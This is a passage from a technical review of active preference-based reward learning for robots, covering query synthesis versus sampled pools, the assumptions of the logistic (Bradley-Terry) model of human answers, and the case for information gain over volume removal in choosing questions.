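The 2017 simulation also used an ideal person, who always chose the trajectory with the higher true reward. The robot allowed for mistakes that this person never made, so it was more cautious than necessary, but no answer misled it. The simulation therefore provides no evidence about what happens when a person misreads a clip or changes her mind.

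The follow-up simulations didn't fill this gap. Bıyık and Sadigh added errors in only one of their six test systems, and they generated those errors with the same logistic formula the robot used to model people's answers. In 2024, Bıyık and colleagues again simulated users who made no errors, to keep noise from affecting their comparison.

### When the robot may choose any feature difference

Sadigh and colleagues also ran a version of the simulation in which the program chose the feature difference φ directly, without having to find two drivable trajectories that produced it. The simulated person could still answer these questions because the answers depended only on φ, but a real person could not, since there would be nothing to watch.

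The methods generally performed better with this freedom. Choosing questions actively still helped, but building them from scratch did not. Sadigh and colleagues explained that a sampled set can cover the space of feature differences well because that space has far fewer dimensions than the space of trajectories. Searching through a list also can't get stuck at a local optimum.

Continuous optimization had no advantage when every φ was available. In the main experiment, synthesis therefore helped only by producing feature differences that random driving seldom produces, and a larger or more cleverly sampled set might have done as well.

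### Ten answers from each person

In the study with people, Sadigh and colleagues asked participants whether they liked the resulting driving, because alignment can't be computed when a person's true weights are unknown.

The robot started from a preset belief about the weights rather than a uniform one, and each person answered ten questions to personalize it. The program then optimized the car's driving for the average of the robot's final belief about that person's weights, a slightly altered version of that average, and a heavily altered one. The person rated the results on a seven-point scale. Comparing the learned weights with the heavily altered ones was a sanity check, while comparing them with the slightly altered ones, which were harder to beat, tested whether they were at least better than others close by.

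People preferred the driving that came from the learned weights, but this doesn't show how much their ten answers contributed to that result. If the preset belief already described sensible driving, altering the weights would tend to make the driving worse, even for someone whose answers had given the robot no information. Measuring the answers' contribution would have required a further comparison, either with the preset belief alone or with weights learned from another participant.

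Most people also ended up with very similar weights. Sadigh and colleagues concluded that they had not yet shown people could use the method to personalize a car, which they attributed to the limits of their features and simulator. Starting with the same belief about everyone's weights may also have contributed, since ten answers can change that belief only by a limited amount.

It can't be the whole explanation, though, because Bıyık and Sadigh got a similar result from much more data. Ten people answered 150 questions each about driving, and their weights were again very close together. Two people differed somewhat, as one preferred a collision to leaving the road and the other regarded some collisions as near misses, acceptable for the sake of speed. About 70 questions were enough for safe and sensible driving in a scenario where the speed was fixed and the program controlled only the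 steering.

The instructions probably made participants' answers more alike. Biyik and colleagues' 2024 paper, which describes the same study, reports that participants were told to aim for safe and efficient driving. In another task, a simulated robot tossed an object towards two baskets, and people could choose either one as the target. The learned weights differed clearly between people who wanted the near basket and people who wanted the far one. So the method can detect differences between people when the task leaves room for disagreement and the features can represent it. The driving studies mostly showed that people agree about driving when they share a goal and their preferences are described with a short list of features.

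### What became of building questions from scratch

Later researchers mostly kept the answer model and the active choice of questions, but many stopped building each question by continuous optimization, partly because of the waiting time. The table gives the average time, in seconds, to produce one question. The first two columns of figures come from Bıyık and Sadigh, and the last from Biyik and colleagues.

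| Task | Built one at a time, 2018 | Batches from a pool, 2018 | Built one at a time, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | 79.2 | 5.5 | 36.4 |
| Tossing | 149.3 | 3.9 | 46.2 |
| Landing a spacecraft | 177.4 | 4.1 | 69.4 |
| Swimming robot | 188.9 | 4.1 | 146.3 |

The batch methods in the 2024 paper took about three seconds per question, so in four minutes a person could answer more than seventy of their questions, compared with six driving questions from the original method. Biyik and colleagues had already shortened the movements in their tasks to keep synthesis workable. Even so, the program could not synthesize questions in a reasonable time for a simulated robot arm with seven controls and 19 time steps, where the two trajectories in each question require 266 control values.

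The comparison is somewhat unfair to synthesis because the batch methods used a pool of trajectories sampled beforehand. Biyik and colleagues acknowledged this, but pointed out that a batch method computes its scores once per batch instead of once per question, and that the original method's random walk would make it inefficient even with a pool.

In both papers, synthesis also learned poorly on the spacecraft and tossing tasks, even when the researchers measured learning by the number of questions instead of by time. They attributed this to the optimization, which can stop at a poor local peak. A fixed set of half a million questions did better on two continuous, high-dimensional tasks, which weakens the 2017 hypothesis that fixed sets are ineffective for such tasks.

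Palan and colleagues kept synthesis but tried to reduce the number of comparisons needed by having the person demonstrate the task first. The robot uses the demonstrations to form a starting belief, which the comparisons then refine. Waiting remained a problem, and Biyik and colleagues report that participants in that study raised concerns about the speed.

Large pools have since become common. Biyik and colleagues again used 500,000 questions for each task, generated by having the robot take random actions. They argued that the pool needs no successful movements, because the robot can learn the weights by comparing bad ones if the questions cover the space of features well. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, built a bank of 50,000 robot-arm trajectories by connecting 5,000 random pairs of start and end positions and bending each path in ten random ways. The robot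 selected pairs from part of this bank by information gain, the later rule that has largely replaced volume removal.

Other researchers questioned whether the robot should try to identify the weights, since many different weights lead to the same driving. On an empty road, for example, the weight on closeness to other cars makes no difference, so asking about it wastes the person's time if the car will only drive there. In 2020 Nils Wilde, Dana Kulić and Stephen Smith proposed a rule based on regret, the reward lost by acting on the wrong weights. The robot looks for two plausible sets of weights where the best trajectory for one would be a poor choice under the other, and asks the person to compare the best trajectory for each. Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues (2024), in *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning*, generalized information gain so that the robot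 need not distinguish between reward functions that lead to equivalent behaviour.

Like the non-active version from 2017, the regret rule generates trajectories by optimizing for two candidate sets of weights. This way of making questions has lasted better than the direct search over steering and acceleration. Each trajectory is good under one of the candidate sets of weights, and an ordinary motion planner can produce it. In *Counterfactual Reasoning and Environment Design for Active Preference Learning*, Tung, Hayes and Roncone (2025) use this approach in a method called CRED, which samples possible rewards from the current belief and, for each one, generates the trajectory the robot should follow if that reward were true. CRED also creates new environments, and they tested it on grid worlds and on navigation with real street maps.

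*CRED* (2026), a later paper on the method, justifies inventing environments by noting that how much a question reveals depends on the surroundings as well as the trajectories, and that traditional preference learning keeps the surroundings fixed. The 2017 method was an exception because it chose the starting positions and the other car's movements along with the two trajectories.

*Active Learning MPC Objective Functions from Preferences* (2026) applies a related idea to model predictive control, in which a controller repeatedly plans a short way ahead and carries out the beginning of its plan. The program picks a starting state unlike those it has already used. It runs the latest learned controller and an alternative, such as a controller from an earlier round, from that state, and the person compares the results. If learning is going well, the person should usually prefer the latest controller's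 result.

A true return to continuous optimization came in May 2026, when Nadagouda, Ahad and colleagues argued in *Active Query Synthesis for Preference Learning* that scoring a huge pool of questions itself takes too much computation. In their model, each item is a point in space, and a person prefers items closer to an ideal point that the program is trying to locate. If the program's belief about this point is roughly bell-shaped, it can directly work out most of the best question: the two items should lie on opposite sides of the belief's average, along the direction in which the belief is most spread out. The program then has to search only for the distance between them, which is a single number. If the person can judge only items from a fixed set, the program uses the ideal question to narrow down the stored pairs, then scores those that remain.

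One of their applications tunes the controller settings of a simulated mobile robot. The program can choose the settings freely and run the controller to see how the robot moves, so unlike the 2017 method, it doesn't have to search for steering commands that would produce a particular feature difference.

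## What the method assumes about the person answering, and the case for it

The answer model of Sadigh and colleagues assumes that one fixed reward function underlies all of a person's answers, and it treats any choice of the lower-reward clip as a random slip. She can therefore pick overtaking today and staying behind tomorrow from the same two clips, as long as the rate at which she prefers one clip to the other stays the same.

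Researchers call such a person noisily rational. Most training of language models on human comparisons rests on the same assumption. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, describe its premise as a hidden reward function that shapes the preferences people express. They point out that a model with a single fixed noise level treats every departure from that reward as uniform random noise rather than bias.

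### Which orderings the model allows

A fixed reward rules out some patterns of answers. If a person picks clip A over clip B more than half the time, A must have the higher reward. If she also usually picks B over C, B's reward is higher than C's. A's reward is therefore higher than C's, so she must usually pick A over C.

The logistic formula also fixes how often she picks one clip over another. The odds are the exponential of the reward gap. Because the gaps add, the odds multiply. If she prefers A to B by two to one and B to C by three to one, she must prefer A to C by six to one, or 86% of the time. This multiplication rule is enough to derive the whole model. Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*, trace that derivation to the statistician I. J. Good in 1955.

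If this person answers each of the three pairs once, her answers can still form a cycle. There is a one-in-fourteen chance that she picks A over B, B over C and C over A, and an equal chance that she gives the three opposite answers. One cycle is therefore no evidence against a fixed reward. It would be evidence against a fixed reward if her usual choices formed a cycle, or if her cycles ran mostly in one direction.

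A driver could easily break the rule by ignoring small differences. Suppose that in each clip of a series, the car goes slightly faster than in the clip before, but also passes slightly closer to the other car. She picks the faster clip from every neighbouring pair because the difference in closeness is too small to matter to her. When she compares the first clip with the last, the difference is large enough to bother her, and she picks the slower one. More answers wouldn't help the robot, because no set of weights fits her usual choices.

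### One reward behind every answer

The model assumes that the person's weights stay the same throughout the session, but a change of mood or the questions themselves can change them. For example, a driver who has just watched a near miss might care more about distance for the next ten questions.

Researchers sometimes try to make this assumption true. To encourage each person to be consistent, Bıyık and colleagues asked participants to rank the features, described in plain language, before their 2019 user studies. That may well have worked, but we can't tell from their results how consistent people would have been without the ranking.

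The reward must also be a weighted sum of the features that the designer listed. Suppose a passenger hates sudden braking, which none of the five driving features measures. If the clips with gentler braking also tend to be slower, the robot will learn from her answers that she dislikes speed. If gentle braking is unrelated to the listed features, her choices will look like random errors. A listed feature can also enter the reward in the wrong way. The program adds up closeness over all the time steps, so one terrifying moment can have the same total as five mildly uncomfortable ones. A driver who judges a clip by its worst moment doesn't have a reward of this form.

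Finally, the formula uses every entry of φ, so it assumes that the person noticed every difference between the clips and gave each its full weight. Bıyık and colleagues give the example of a household robot that asks whether it should reach for a plate at 4.9 or 5.1 metres per second, a difference nobody could see. The logistic formula partly covers this case, because a small difference in a feature usually means a small reward gap, for which the formula predicts a nearly even choice.

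The model doesn't account for differences that are important but hard to see. A driver may care a lot about keeping clear of the other car, yet watch only her own car and miss how close the two came. Her weight on closeness is large, so the model predicts a confident answer when she is guessing.

### Mistakes as random slips

The method multiplies together the probabilities of all the answers, which assumes that a slip on one question doesn't make a slip on the next more likely. Suppose a person with the tailgater's weights, who likes speed and following closely, mixes up the two cars on the screen and doesn't notice for five questions. If each question resembles the φ = (1, −2) example, in which the tailgater picks A 90% of the time and the dawdler 10%, each wrong answer multiplies the odds in favour of the dawdler by nine. After five wrong answers, those odds have grown by a factor of about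 59,000, because the method counts her one mistake as five separate pieces of evidence.

The formula also fixes how quickly errors become rarer as the reward gap grows. At a gap of 6 it predicts a wrong answer about once in 400 questions. But people are about as likely to glance at their phone or press the wrong button on an easy question as on a hard one. Someone who had such a lapse on 6% of questions and answered those at random would be wrong at least 3% of the time however large the gap, about twelve times the predicted rate at a gap of 6. In 2017 Paul Christiano and colleagues, who used the same formula to train simulated robots and game-playing programs, allowed for such lapses by assuming that people answer at random 10% of the time.

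In the model, how hard a question is depends only on the size of the gap in reward, so the model can also underestimate how consistently people answer when the gap is small. For example, two clips might show the same overtaking manoeuvre, except that in one the car drifts slightly out of its lane. The model predicts a nearly even choice, but almost anyone who notices the drift would pick the other clip. Choosing between overtaking and staying behind can be difficult even when the gap is larger, because it means trading speed against safety.

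The remaining assumption about slips is that one noise level applies to everybody and to every question. Most versions of the formula multiply the reward gap by a rationality coefficient, β. Horter and colleagues note that researchers usually fix it at a constant, which assumes that all the people answering are equally reliable. A driving instructor and someone who has never driven would then make the same number of slips at the same gap. So would one person judging speed, which is easy to see in a clip, and judging distance, which may not be. (Some researchers argue that the robot should estimate β for each person.)

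### No way to say "I can't tell"

The 2017 method requires the person to give one of two answers, which is awkward for some pairs of clips. For example, if the car hits another vehicle in one clip and leaves the road in the other, a driver might find both unacceptable and have no idea how to rank them.

Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, proved that a person who is forced to choose between options she can't compare will look irrational to the robot. She may choose at random, and so reverse her answer when the same options come up again. Under the logistic model, an even split can only mean that the two clips have the same reward. That would be correct for an indifferent driver, who would start to lean towards the collision if it became slightly gentler, but a driver who can't compare the two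 outcomes might remain exactly as torn.

A third answer removes some of the pressure. Bıyık and colleagues added an "About Equal" option and a number δ for the smallest difference in reward that the person can perceive. If g is A's reward minus B's, the probabilities become:

p(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(δ − g))

p(B) = 1 / (1 + exp(δ + g))

p(About Equal) = (exp(2δ) − 1) · p(A) · p(B)

They used δ = 1 in their simulations. With no gap, a person then says "About Equal" 46% of the time and picks each clip 27% of the time. With a gap of 2, she picks the better clip 73% of the time, says "About Equal" 22%, and picks the worse clip 5%. Setting δ to zero gives the original formula.

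*Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback* (2021) goes further and lets people indicate how strongly they prefer one option. Both designs collect more information than a forced choice, but they still place every pair on a single scale of better and worse. An "About Equal" answer means the rewards are close, so the driver who can't compare a collision with leaving the road still has no accurate answer to give.

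### How the length of the weights fixes the assumed reliability

Sadigh and colleagues restricted the weights to the unit ball because, they argued, the scale of w does not change the person's preference. That reason is sufficient if the person never makes mistakes. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, describe an error-free version of the model, in which each answer requires only that the chosen trajectory's reward be at least as high as the other's. In experiments with that version, they could give all the candidate weights the same length without losing anything.

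The length of w matters in the logistic model because we can infer only the product of β and w from a person's answers. The 2017 formula leaves out β, which is equivalent to setting it to 1, so the length of w must also represent how reliably the person answers. In principle, the method can therefore represent less consistent people with shorter weight vectors, but it can't represent anyone more consistent than the longest permitted vector implies.

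That limit can be quite low. The reward gap can't exceed the length of φ, which is 2.24 for φ = (2, 1), so the model can't give anyone more than about a 90% chance of picking the better clip. The model predicts about ten wrong answers to a hundred such questions, even for a driver who gets them all right, so the robot would learn from her more slowly than her answers justified.

Changing a feature's units changes the limit. If the designer switches the distance entry in φ from metres to feet, the query becomes (2, 3.3) and the highest possible reliability rises from 90% to 98%, although the person and the clips are the same. The switch also makes the robot start out expecting people to care more about distance. The permitted weights on distance cover the same range of numbers as before, but a weight of 0.5 per foot is 3.3 times as strong as a weight of 0.5 per metre.

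In 2019, Bıyık and colleagues removed the dependence on units by rescaling each feature to have a variance of 1 when the robot moved at random. Their simulated people all had weights of length 1. But this ties the assumed reliability to how much the features vary under random movement. If the features are uncorrelated and roughly bell-shaped, such a simulated person picks the better of two random trajectories about 73% of the time. Real people could be much better or worse than that, and the rescaling uses no information about them.

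### Where the logistic formula comes from

The oldest defence of the model as a theory of choice is Duncan Luce's, from 1959. *A Canon of Probabilistic Rationality* (2020) states his result in terms of two conditions:

- Positivity: when someone chooses between two options, each has some chance of winning.
- The choice axiom: the chance of choosing an option from a large set equals the chance of narrowing the set down to a smaller one that contains it, times the chance of choosing it from the smaller set.

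If every option has a nonzero chance of being chosen, the choice axiom is equivalent to saying that the odds between two options don't depend on what else is available. If a driver picks overtaking twice as often as staying behind, that ratio must stay the same when a third clip, of the car pulling over, is added.

Luce proved that anyone who meets both conditions chooses as if each option had a fixed number, picking it with probability proportional to the exponential of that number. With two options, this is the 2017 formula. The result is attractive because it derives the reward function from conditions on choices, which other people can observe, without separately assuming that people have one in their heads.

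The best-known problem with the axiom concerns near-duplicates. Suppose a driver is evenly split between overtaking and staying behind, and the designer adds a second, almost identical overtaking clip. She would presumably still choose to stay behind half the time and divide the rest between the two overtaking clips, but the axiom implies that she would pick each of the three clips a third of the time. This exact problem doesn't arise in the 2017 method, which shows only two clips at once. But the axiom is a less convincing reason to use the formula if people break it so easily. Luce defended it mainly for simple decisions. Hamilton and colleagues report that he expected the outcome of complex, multi-stage choices to depend on how people grouped the options along the way. Comparing two driving manoeuvres that differ in speed, position and risk may not be simple in Luce's sense.

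The 2017 formula can also be derived by assuming that people perceive rewards with some error. Each time a person watches a clip, her impression of it is its true reward plus a random error, and she picks the clip that made the better impression. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025) notes that this error term lets a person answer differently when shown the same pair again. If the errors are independent and follow a Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve with a longer tail on the high side, then the difference between two errors follows the logistic curve. The chance that the better clip makes the better impression is then exactly what the 2017 formula gives.

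Hamilton and colleagues describe a justification for Gumbel-distributed errors that W. A. Thompson and Jagbir Singh gave in 1967. If a person's impression comes from averaging many small stimuli, her errors approach a normal distribution, but if only the strongest stimulus counts, they approach a Gumbel distribution for many common kinds of stimulus. The logistic formula therefore suits a viewer who judges a clip by its most striking moment better than one who weighs the whole clip. That fits awkwardly with a reward that adds up features over every time step.

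Normally distributed errors give a different model, which the psychologist Louis Thurstone introduced in 1927. *A tutorial on learning from preferences and choices with Gaussian Processes* (2024) points out that this model doesn't satisfy Luce's axiom and doesn't lead to a comparable formula for choosing among several options. For choices between two options, however, Hamilton and colleagues say the two models usually fit data very similarly. If the models' curves are scaled to match as closely as possible, they differ by less than one percentage point at every gap.

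The difference shows up in rare mistakes. At a gap of 6, the logistic curve predicts about one wrong answer in 400, and the matching normal curve about one in 5,000. A robot that uses the logistic model will therefore change its belief less after such a mistake, which is a modest practical advantage because people sometimes press the wrong button.

Jeon and colleagues offer a third justification, based on Herbert Simon's idea that people settle for an option that is good enough instead of searching for the best. They describe such a person by how far her choices fall short of the best available reward on average. Many probability distributions could produce the same average shortfall. They pick the one with the most entropy, meaning the most uncertainty about what she will choose, because any other would add an assumption about her. The result is the logistic formula and its extension to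 larger sets of options. A larger average shortfall corresponds to a lower β.

This argument adds little when there are only two options. The average shortfall is then the reward gap times the chance of picking the worse clip, so the shortfall and the gap determine that chance without any appeal to entropy. Suppose a person falls short by 0.24 on average. At a gap of 2, she must pick the worse clip 12% of the time, which matches the logistic formula with β = 1. At a gap of 4, the same shortfall means picking the worse clip 6% of the time, whereas the formula with β = 1 predicts 2%. Getting the logistic curve across different questions requires assuming that β stays constant while the shortfall changes, and Simon's idea gives no reason to expect that.

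An older entropy argument, which Hamilton and colleagues credit to Robert Henery in 1986 and Harry Joe in 1988, avoids this problem by considering all the pairs together. Among the sets of probabilities that make the expected number of comparisons each clip wins equal the number it actually won, the set with the most entropy follows the Bradley-Terry model. This is a good reason for a statistician to choose the model when only win totals are available. It is a weaker reason to think that people choose this way, and Luce doubted that the entropy principle applied to human choice at all.

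Hamilton and colleagues collect many more derivations, including one in which the formula is the simplest, measured by the number of arithmetic operations, that meets a few obvious requirements. Having so many derivations makes the formula a natural first choice, but they can't establish that people follow it, because each starts from assumptions that people may not satisfy.

### Why researchers keep using it

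Bıyık and colleagues describe the model as backed by neuroscience and psychology and routinely used. Its defenders also have practical reasons.

The broadest argument for the assumption is that the same formula can interpret almost anything a person does. Jeon and colleagues treat every kind of feedback as an approximately rational choice from a set of options. A designer has to specify the options and which robot trajectory each one corresponds to. For example, switching a robot off corresponds to a trajectory in which it stops and stays still, and leaving it running corresponds to whatever it was about to do. If someone switches it off, the robot can conclude that the person probably preferred the first trajectory. Demonstrations, physical corrections and spoken instructions can be interpreted in the same way. If the pieces of feedback are independent once the reward is known, the robot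 can combine them by multiplying their probabilities.

Comparisons are the simplest case because the person's options are the two trajectories on the screen. With a demonstration, the robot must assume which other movements the person could have made, and Jeon and colleagues warn that a wrong assumption can make it learn the wrong reward.

Jeon and colleagues also tested the benefit of combining kinds of feedback. In small grid worlds with three features, a simulated robot could ask for a demonstration or a comparison. Demonstrations were the better choice at first, when the robot had little information about the reward, and comparisons were better later for fine-tuning. The simulated people made no mistakes, and the robot treated every answer as a strict constraint. The experiment therefore supports a common framework but provides no evidence that human errors follow the logistic curve.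 They acknowledged that a robot with a wrong model of the person could end up with a worse reward function than a designer would have written by hand.

The formula also makes the 2017 method's computations manageable, because it gives the belief a single peak. Thurstone's curve would do the same, so this supports smooth noise in general more than the logistic curve in particular.

A stronger argument is that assuming some noise is much better than assuming none. Jeon and colleagues observe that most earlier methods for recovering a reward from comparisons used constraints instead of probabilities. If a program enforces those constraints strictly, one slip permanently eliminates the person's true weights. Someone who is 90% reliable on each question has only a 35% chance of getting all ten right in a set of ten, so strict elimination would discard the true weights for about two such people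 in three. With the logistic formula, a slip only lowers the probability of the true weights, and later answers can restore it. The noise level and the shape of the curve don't have to be quite right for this to work, but the slips do have to be occasional and unrelated to each other.

The model remains standard in 2026. Most successors to the 2017 method in robotics kept it, and Freedman (2026), in *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment*, calls it the dominant model for the safety fine-tuning of large language models. Freedman accepts that it misses some nuances of human decision-making, but it does capture people's tendency to make more mistakes when two options are close in value, which Freedman thinks probably explains its success. Freedman also fits individual people's reward functions with β fixed at 1.

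Success with language models is only partly reassuring for robots. Developers can train a language model on many thousands of comparisons, enough for independent mistakes to largely cancel out. Participants in the 2017 driving study gave only ten answers each, so one mistake made up a tenth of the robot's data about that person. In both cases, errors that are all in the same direction don't cancel out.

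## The view that the robot should ask questions people can answer

One response to human mistakes is to change the robot's questions, as Bıyık and colleagues proposed in *Asking Easy Questions* in 2019. They accepted the logistic model of people's errors but attributed many of those errors to the questions, because volume removal leads the robot to ask about clips that people can barely tell apart.

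Their household robot, which asks whether to reach for a plate at 4.9 or 5.1 metres per second, shows how this happens. The robot initially treats every speed from 0 to 10 metres per second as equally likely to be the person's favourite, and volume removal favours questions whose two answers are equally likely. The choice between 4.9 and 5.1 qualifies because half of the possible favourites lie on each side of 5. A choice between 2 and 8 would split the range at the same point, and most people could answer it easily, but volume removal does not rank it any higher.

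### Two identical clips get the top score

The problem is worst when the two clips are identical. Bıyık and colleagues proved that, with the logistic formula, no question has a higher volume-removal score than such a pair.

A pair of identical clips gets the highest possible score. The score is the probability of the less likely answer, so it can't exceed one-half. Identical clips have the same feature totals, so φ is zero and the reward gap w · φ is zero whatever the weights are. The logistic formula then gives each answer a probability of exactly one-half, and averaging over the robot's belief leaves it at one-half.

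This is true of any belief, so an identical pair scores just as well at the end of a session as at the start. It is also true of questions with more than two clips. The average amount of belief that an answer removes is then 1 minus the sum of the squared probabilities of the answers. With K clips that sum is at least 1/K, so the score is at most 1 − 1/K, and K identical clips reach it. (The published proof squares the probabilities before averaging over the weights, whereas the rule itself squares them afterwards. Both versions have the same maximum.)

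In the example with three drivers, the identical pair scores 0.50, compared with 0.47 for the φ = (1, −2) query and 0.37 for the φ = (2, 1) query. But the robot learns nothing from the answer to an identical pair, because the answer halves the belief in all three drivers and rescaling returns each to one-third.

The 2017 guarantee does not prevent this. A robot that asked k questions, each comparing two identical options, would remove 1 − 2⁻ᵏ of the volume, or 99.9% after ten questions. No strategy can remove more in ten questions, so this robot would easily satisfy the guarantee, yet its rescaled belief would be the same as when it started. Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback*, conceded that the guarantee reveals little about learning because it concerns the belief before rescaling.

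An identical pair only ties with useful questions whose answers are evenly balanced. For example, a query with φ = (1.2, −1.6) also scores 0.50. The tailgater would pick A 88% of the time, the dawdler 12% and the brisk driver 50%. If the difference between the clips shrinks to a tenth, so that φ = (0.12, −0.16), the tailgater's chance of picking A falls to 55% and the dawdler's rises to 45%, but the average stays at 50% and the score at 0.50. Volume removal therefore gives the same score to a question that two of the drivers could answer confidently and one that all three would find nearly impossible.

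### Subtracting the person's own uncertainty

Bıyık and colleagues proposed scoring each question by its information gain, the expected fall in the robot's uncertainty about the weights. They measured uncertainty as entropy, in bits. A choice between two equally likely answers has an entropy of 1 bit. A 60:40 choice has 0.97 bits, a 90:10 choice has 0.47, and a choice whose answer is certain has 0.

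Information gain is easier to calculate from the answers than from the weights. By Bayes' rule, an answer multiplies the probability of each w by p(answer | w) / p(answer). The expected fall in uncertainty about the weights is the average logarithm of that ratio, to base 2. Since the logarithm of a ratio is a difference, the average splits into two parts:

information gain = H(answer) − E[H(answer | w)]

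H(answer) is the robot's uncertainty about which answer it will get. H(answer | w) is the uncertainty that would remain if the robot knew the person's weights, which represents how unsure the person herself is. E averages this remaining uncertainty over the robot's belief about the weights. A question scores well if the robot can't predict the answer but the person would give it confidently, whatever her weights are.

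For the φ = (1, −2) query, the robot gives A a 47% chance of being chosen, so its uncertainty about the answer is almost 1 bit. The tailgater and the dawdler would each choose with 90% reliability, so their answers each have 0.47 bits of uncertainty, while the brisk driver's has 0.97. The average is 0.64, which leaves a gain of 0.36 bits. For the φ = (2, 1) query, the robot's uncertainty is 0.95 bits and the average for the drivers' answers is 0.80, so the gain is 0.14 bits. For an identical pair, the uncertainty is 1 bit for the robot and for each driver's answer, so the gain is zero, the lowest possible score.

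Volume removal amounts to using H(answer) alone, because with two answers both measures are highest when the answers are evenly balanced. (Bıyık and Sadigh described it in 2018 as maximizing the entropy of the answer given w. Read literally, that is the person's own uncertainty, which information gain subtracts, but their comparison with uncertainty sampling suggests that they meant the robot's.)

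The program estimates both parts of the new rule from the same sample of weights that it already draws for volume removal, and the amount of computation grows at the same rate. Bıyık and colleagues did not have to add a separate bonus for easy questions, because trying to learn as much as possible already favors them.

### Which score did the 2017 program use?

The theorem about identical pairs depends on the logistic formula. The 2017 method updates the belief with a substitute, min(1, exp(I · (w · φ))), under which an identical pair removes nothing from the belief and scores zero. The table shows how each way of scoring would rank the questions in the three-driver example.

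| Query | Volume removal, logistic | Volume removal, substitute | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| φ = (2, 1) | 0.37 | 0.11 | 0.14 bits |
| φ = (1, −2) | 0.47 | 0.30 | 0.36 bits |
| φ = (1.2, −1.6) | 0.50 | 0.29 | 0.32 bits |
| φ = (0.12, −0.16) | 0.50 | 0.06 | 0.005 bits |
| Identical pair | 0.50 | 0 | 0 bits |

With the substitute, volume removal ranks the five questions in the same order as information gain. This makes sense because the substitute reduces belief only in weights that contradict the answer, and reduces it more when the contradiction is larger, so a question on which everyone is nearly indifferent can't remove much.

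So it matters which function Sadigh and colleagues actually maximized, and the papers leave some doubt. Bıyık and Sadigh, who follow the 2017 method, introduce the substitute to speed up sampling, but then write the score with p(I | w), the same symbol they have just approximated. Their comparison with entropy fits the logistic version, as does the 2019 theorem. If the 2017 program scored questions with the substitute, the theorem describes the published formula and not the program. We would then have less need to explain volume removal's success in practice by saying that its search got stuck on local peaks.

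The 2019 experiments probably used the logistic version, since volume removal produced several pairs that participants couldn't tell apart. Their results therefore support information gain over the rule as written, but may overstate information gain's advantage over the original program.

### An earlier warning about removing belief

The weakness of volume removal was partly known before the driving method appeared in 2017. Golovin, Krause and Ray had studied a general version of the problem in *Near-Optimal Bayesian Active Learning with Noisy Observations* (2010).

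They turned noisy answers into reliable ones by splitting each hypothesis into copies. In the driving case, a copy would combine one set of weights with a complete list of the slips the person will make. Each copy fixes every answer in advance, so an answer rules out some copies for certain. The volume in the 2017 method is the total probability of the copies that remain. But the robot only needs to know the weights. An answer about a pair of identical options rules out half the copies of every set of weights, so all the volume it removes is information about slips.

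Golovin and colleagues showed how expensive this confusion can be. Suppose there are n equally likely possibilities in two groups, with the last possibility alone in one group and all the others together in the other. The robot needs to find out only which group contains the truth. For each possibility, it can ask whether that one is true. The best strategy is to ask about the last possibility, which settles the matter in one question. But every question removes the same amount of probability on average, so a robot that greedily removes probability may ask about the others first, and will then need about n/2 questions. With 100 possibilities, that means about 50 questions instead of one. (The tie isn't essential, because making the last possibility slightly less likely than the rest would force the greedy robot to leave it until the end.)

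Simulations by Golovin and colleagues suggest that the problem isn't confined to contrived cases. They tried to identify which of four economic theories a simulated person followed when choosing between lotteries, with errors that followed the logistic formula. Over 1,000 runs, choosing questions by removing probability or by uncertainty sampling identified the right theory significantly less often than asking random questions, while choosing them by information gain identified it more often. A new rule that Golovin and colleagues designed for the purpose did better still, although information gain did marginally better when the details of each theory were also uncertain.

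Golovin and colleagues also constructed a case in which choosing questions by information gain fails badly. A version of it could occur in a driving study. Suppose there is an even chance that a participant has mixed up the two cars on the screen and so reverses all her answers. A check question would reveal whether she has, but nothing about her weights. Until the robot has asked it, an ordinary comparison reveals nothing about her weights either, because her answer is as likely to be reversed as not. Each of these questions therefore has an information gain of zero, even though a few of them together could reveal what she wants. In the original construction, which has 1,024 groups, a good strategy finds the right group in 11 questions. The greedy strategy scores those questions at zero, so it rules out groups one at a time and needs about 512 questions.

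At first sight this contradicts a guarantee in the 2019 paper. Bıyık and colleagues stated that information gain collects at least 1 − ε times as much information as the best series of questions, after log(1/ε) times as many questions. Two differences keep the results apart:

- Golovin and colleagues counted the questions needed to identify the right group for certain, while the guarantee concerns the share of the available information that the robot has gathered. A robot could have 95% of the information and still need many questions to be certain.
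- Their example relies on one mistake that affects every answer. The logistic model rules this out by treating slips on different questions as independent.

The second difference is reassuring only if the assumption that participants don't mix up the cars is correct. If they sometimes do, choosing questions by information gain won't lead the robot to check.

The 2019 guarantee had a different flaw, and Bıyık and colleagues withdrew it in their 2020 paper. The proof relied on ordinary diminishing returns, which hold only on average over the possible answers. Because the robot chooses each question based on the last answer, the proof needed the adaptive form used in the 2017 theorem. That form requires that no answer raise a question's value, and information gain does not meet this requirement.

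The three drivers show why. At the start, the φ = (2, 1) query is worth 0.14 bits. If the robot asks the φ = (1, −2) query first and the answer is A, the value of the φ = (2, 1) query falls to 0.09 bits. If the answer is B, its value rises to 0.19 bits, because the brisk driver and the dawdler are then the main candidates, and the φ = (2, 1) query separates those two well. The average over both answers is slightly below 0.14 bits, so diminishing returns still hold on average.

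The guarantee for volume removal therefore applies to a quantity that doesn't measure how much the robot learns. Information gain does measure this but has no guarantee, so the choice between the two methods has to rest on experiments.

### "About Equal" and when to stop

Another way to make questions easier is to let people answer without choosing, as Bıyık and colleagues did with the "About Equal" option and its threshold δ.

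The option also weakens the case for showing identical clips. With δ = 1, "About Equal" is the most likely answer to an identical pair. Because the three answers aren't equally likely, the pair removes 0.642 of the belief on average, a little below the maximum of two-thirds. In the three-driver example, the φ = (1, −2) query now scores 0.661, higher than the identical pair, but the φ = (2, 1) query still scores lower, at 0.636. Information gain doesn't need the option for this purpose, because an identical pair scores zero with or without it.

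In simulations, the option consistently reduced the number of wrong answers. The "About Equal" answers were also useful in themselves, since they told the robot that the two rewards were close. When the program threw those answers away, it learned more slowly in three of the four tasks. A robot that had to learn δ along with the weights did worse than one that knew it, but still did better than one that forced a choice. (For that test, each simulated person had a different δ between 0 and 2.)

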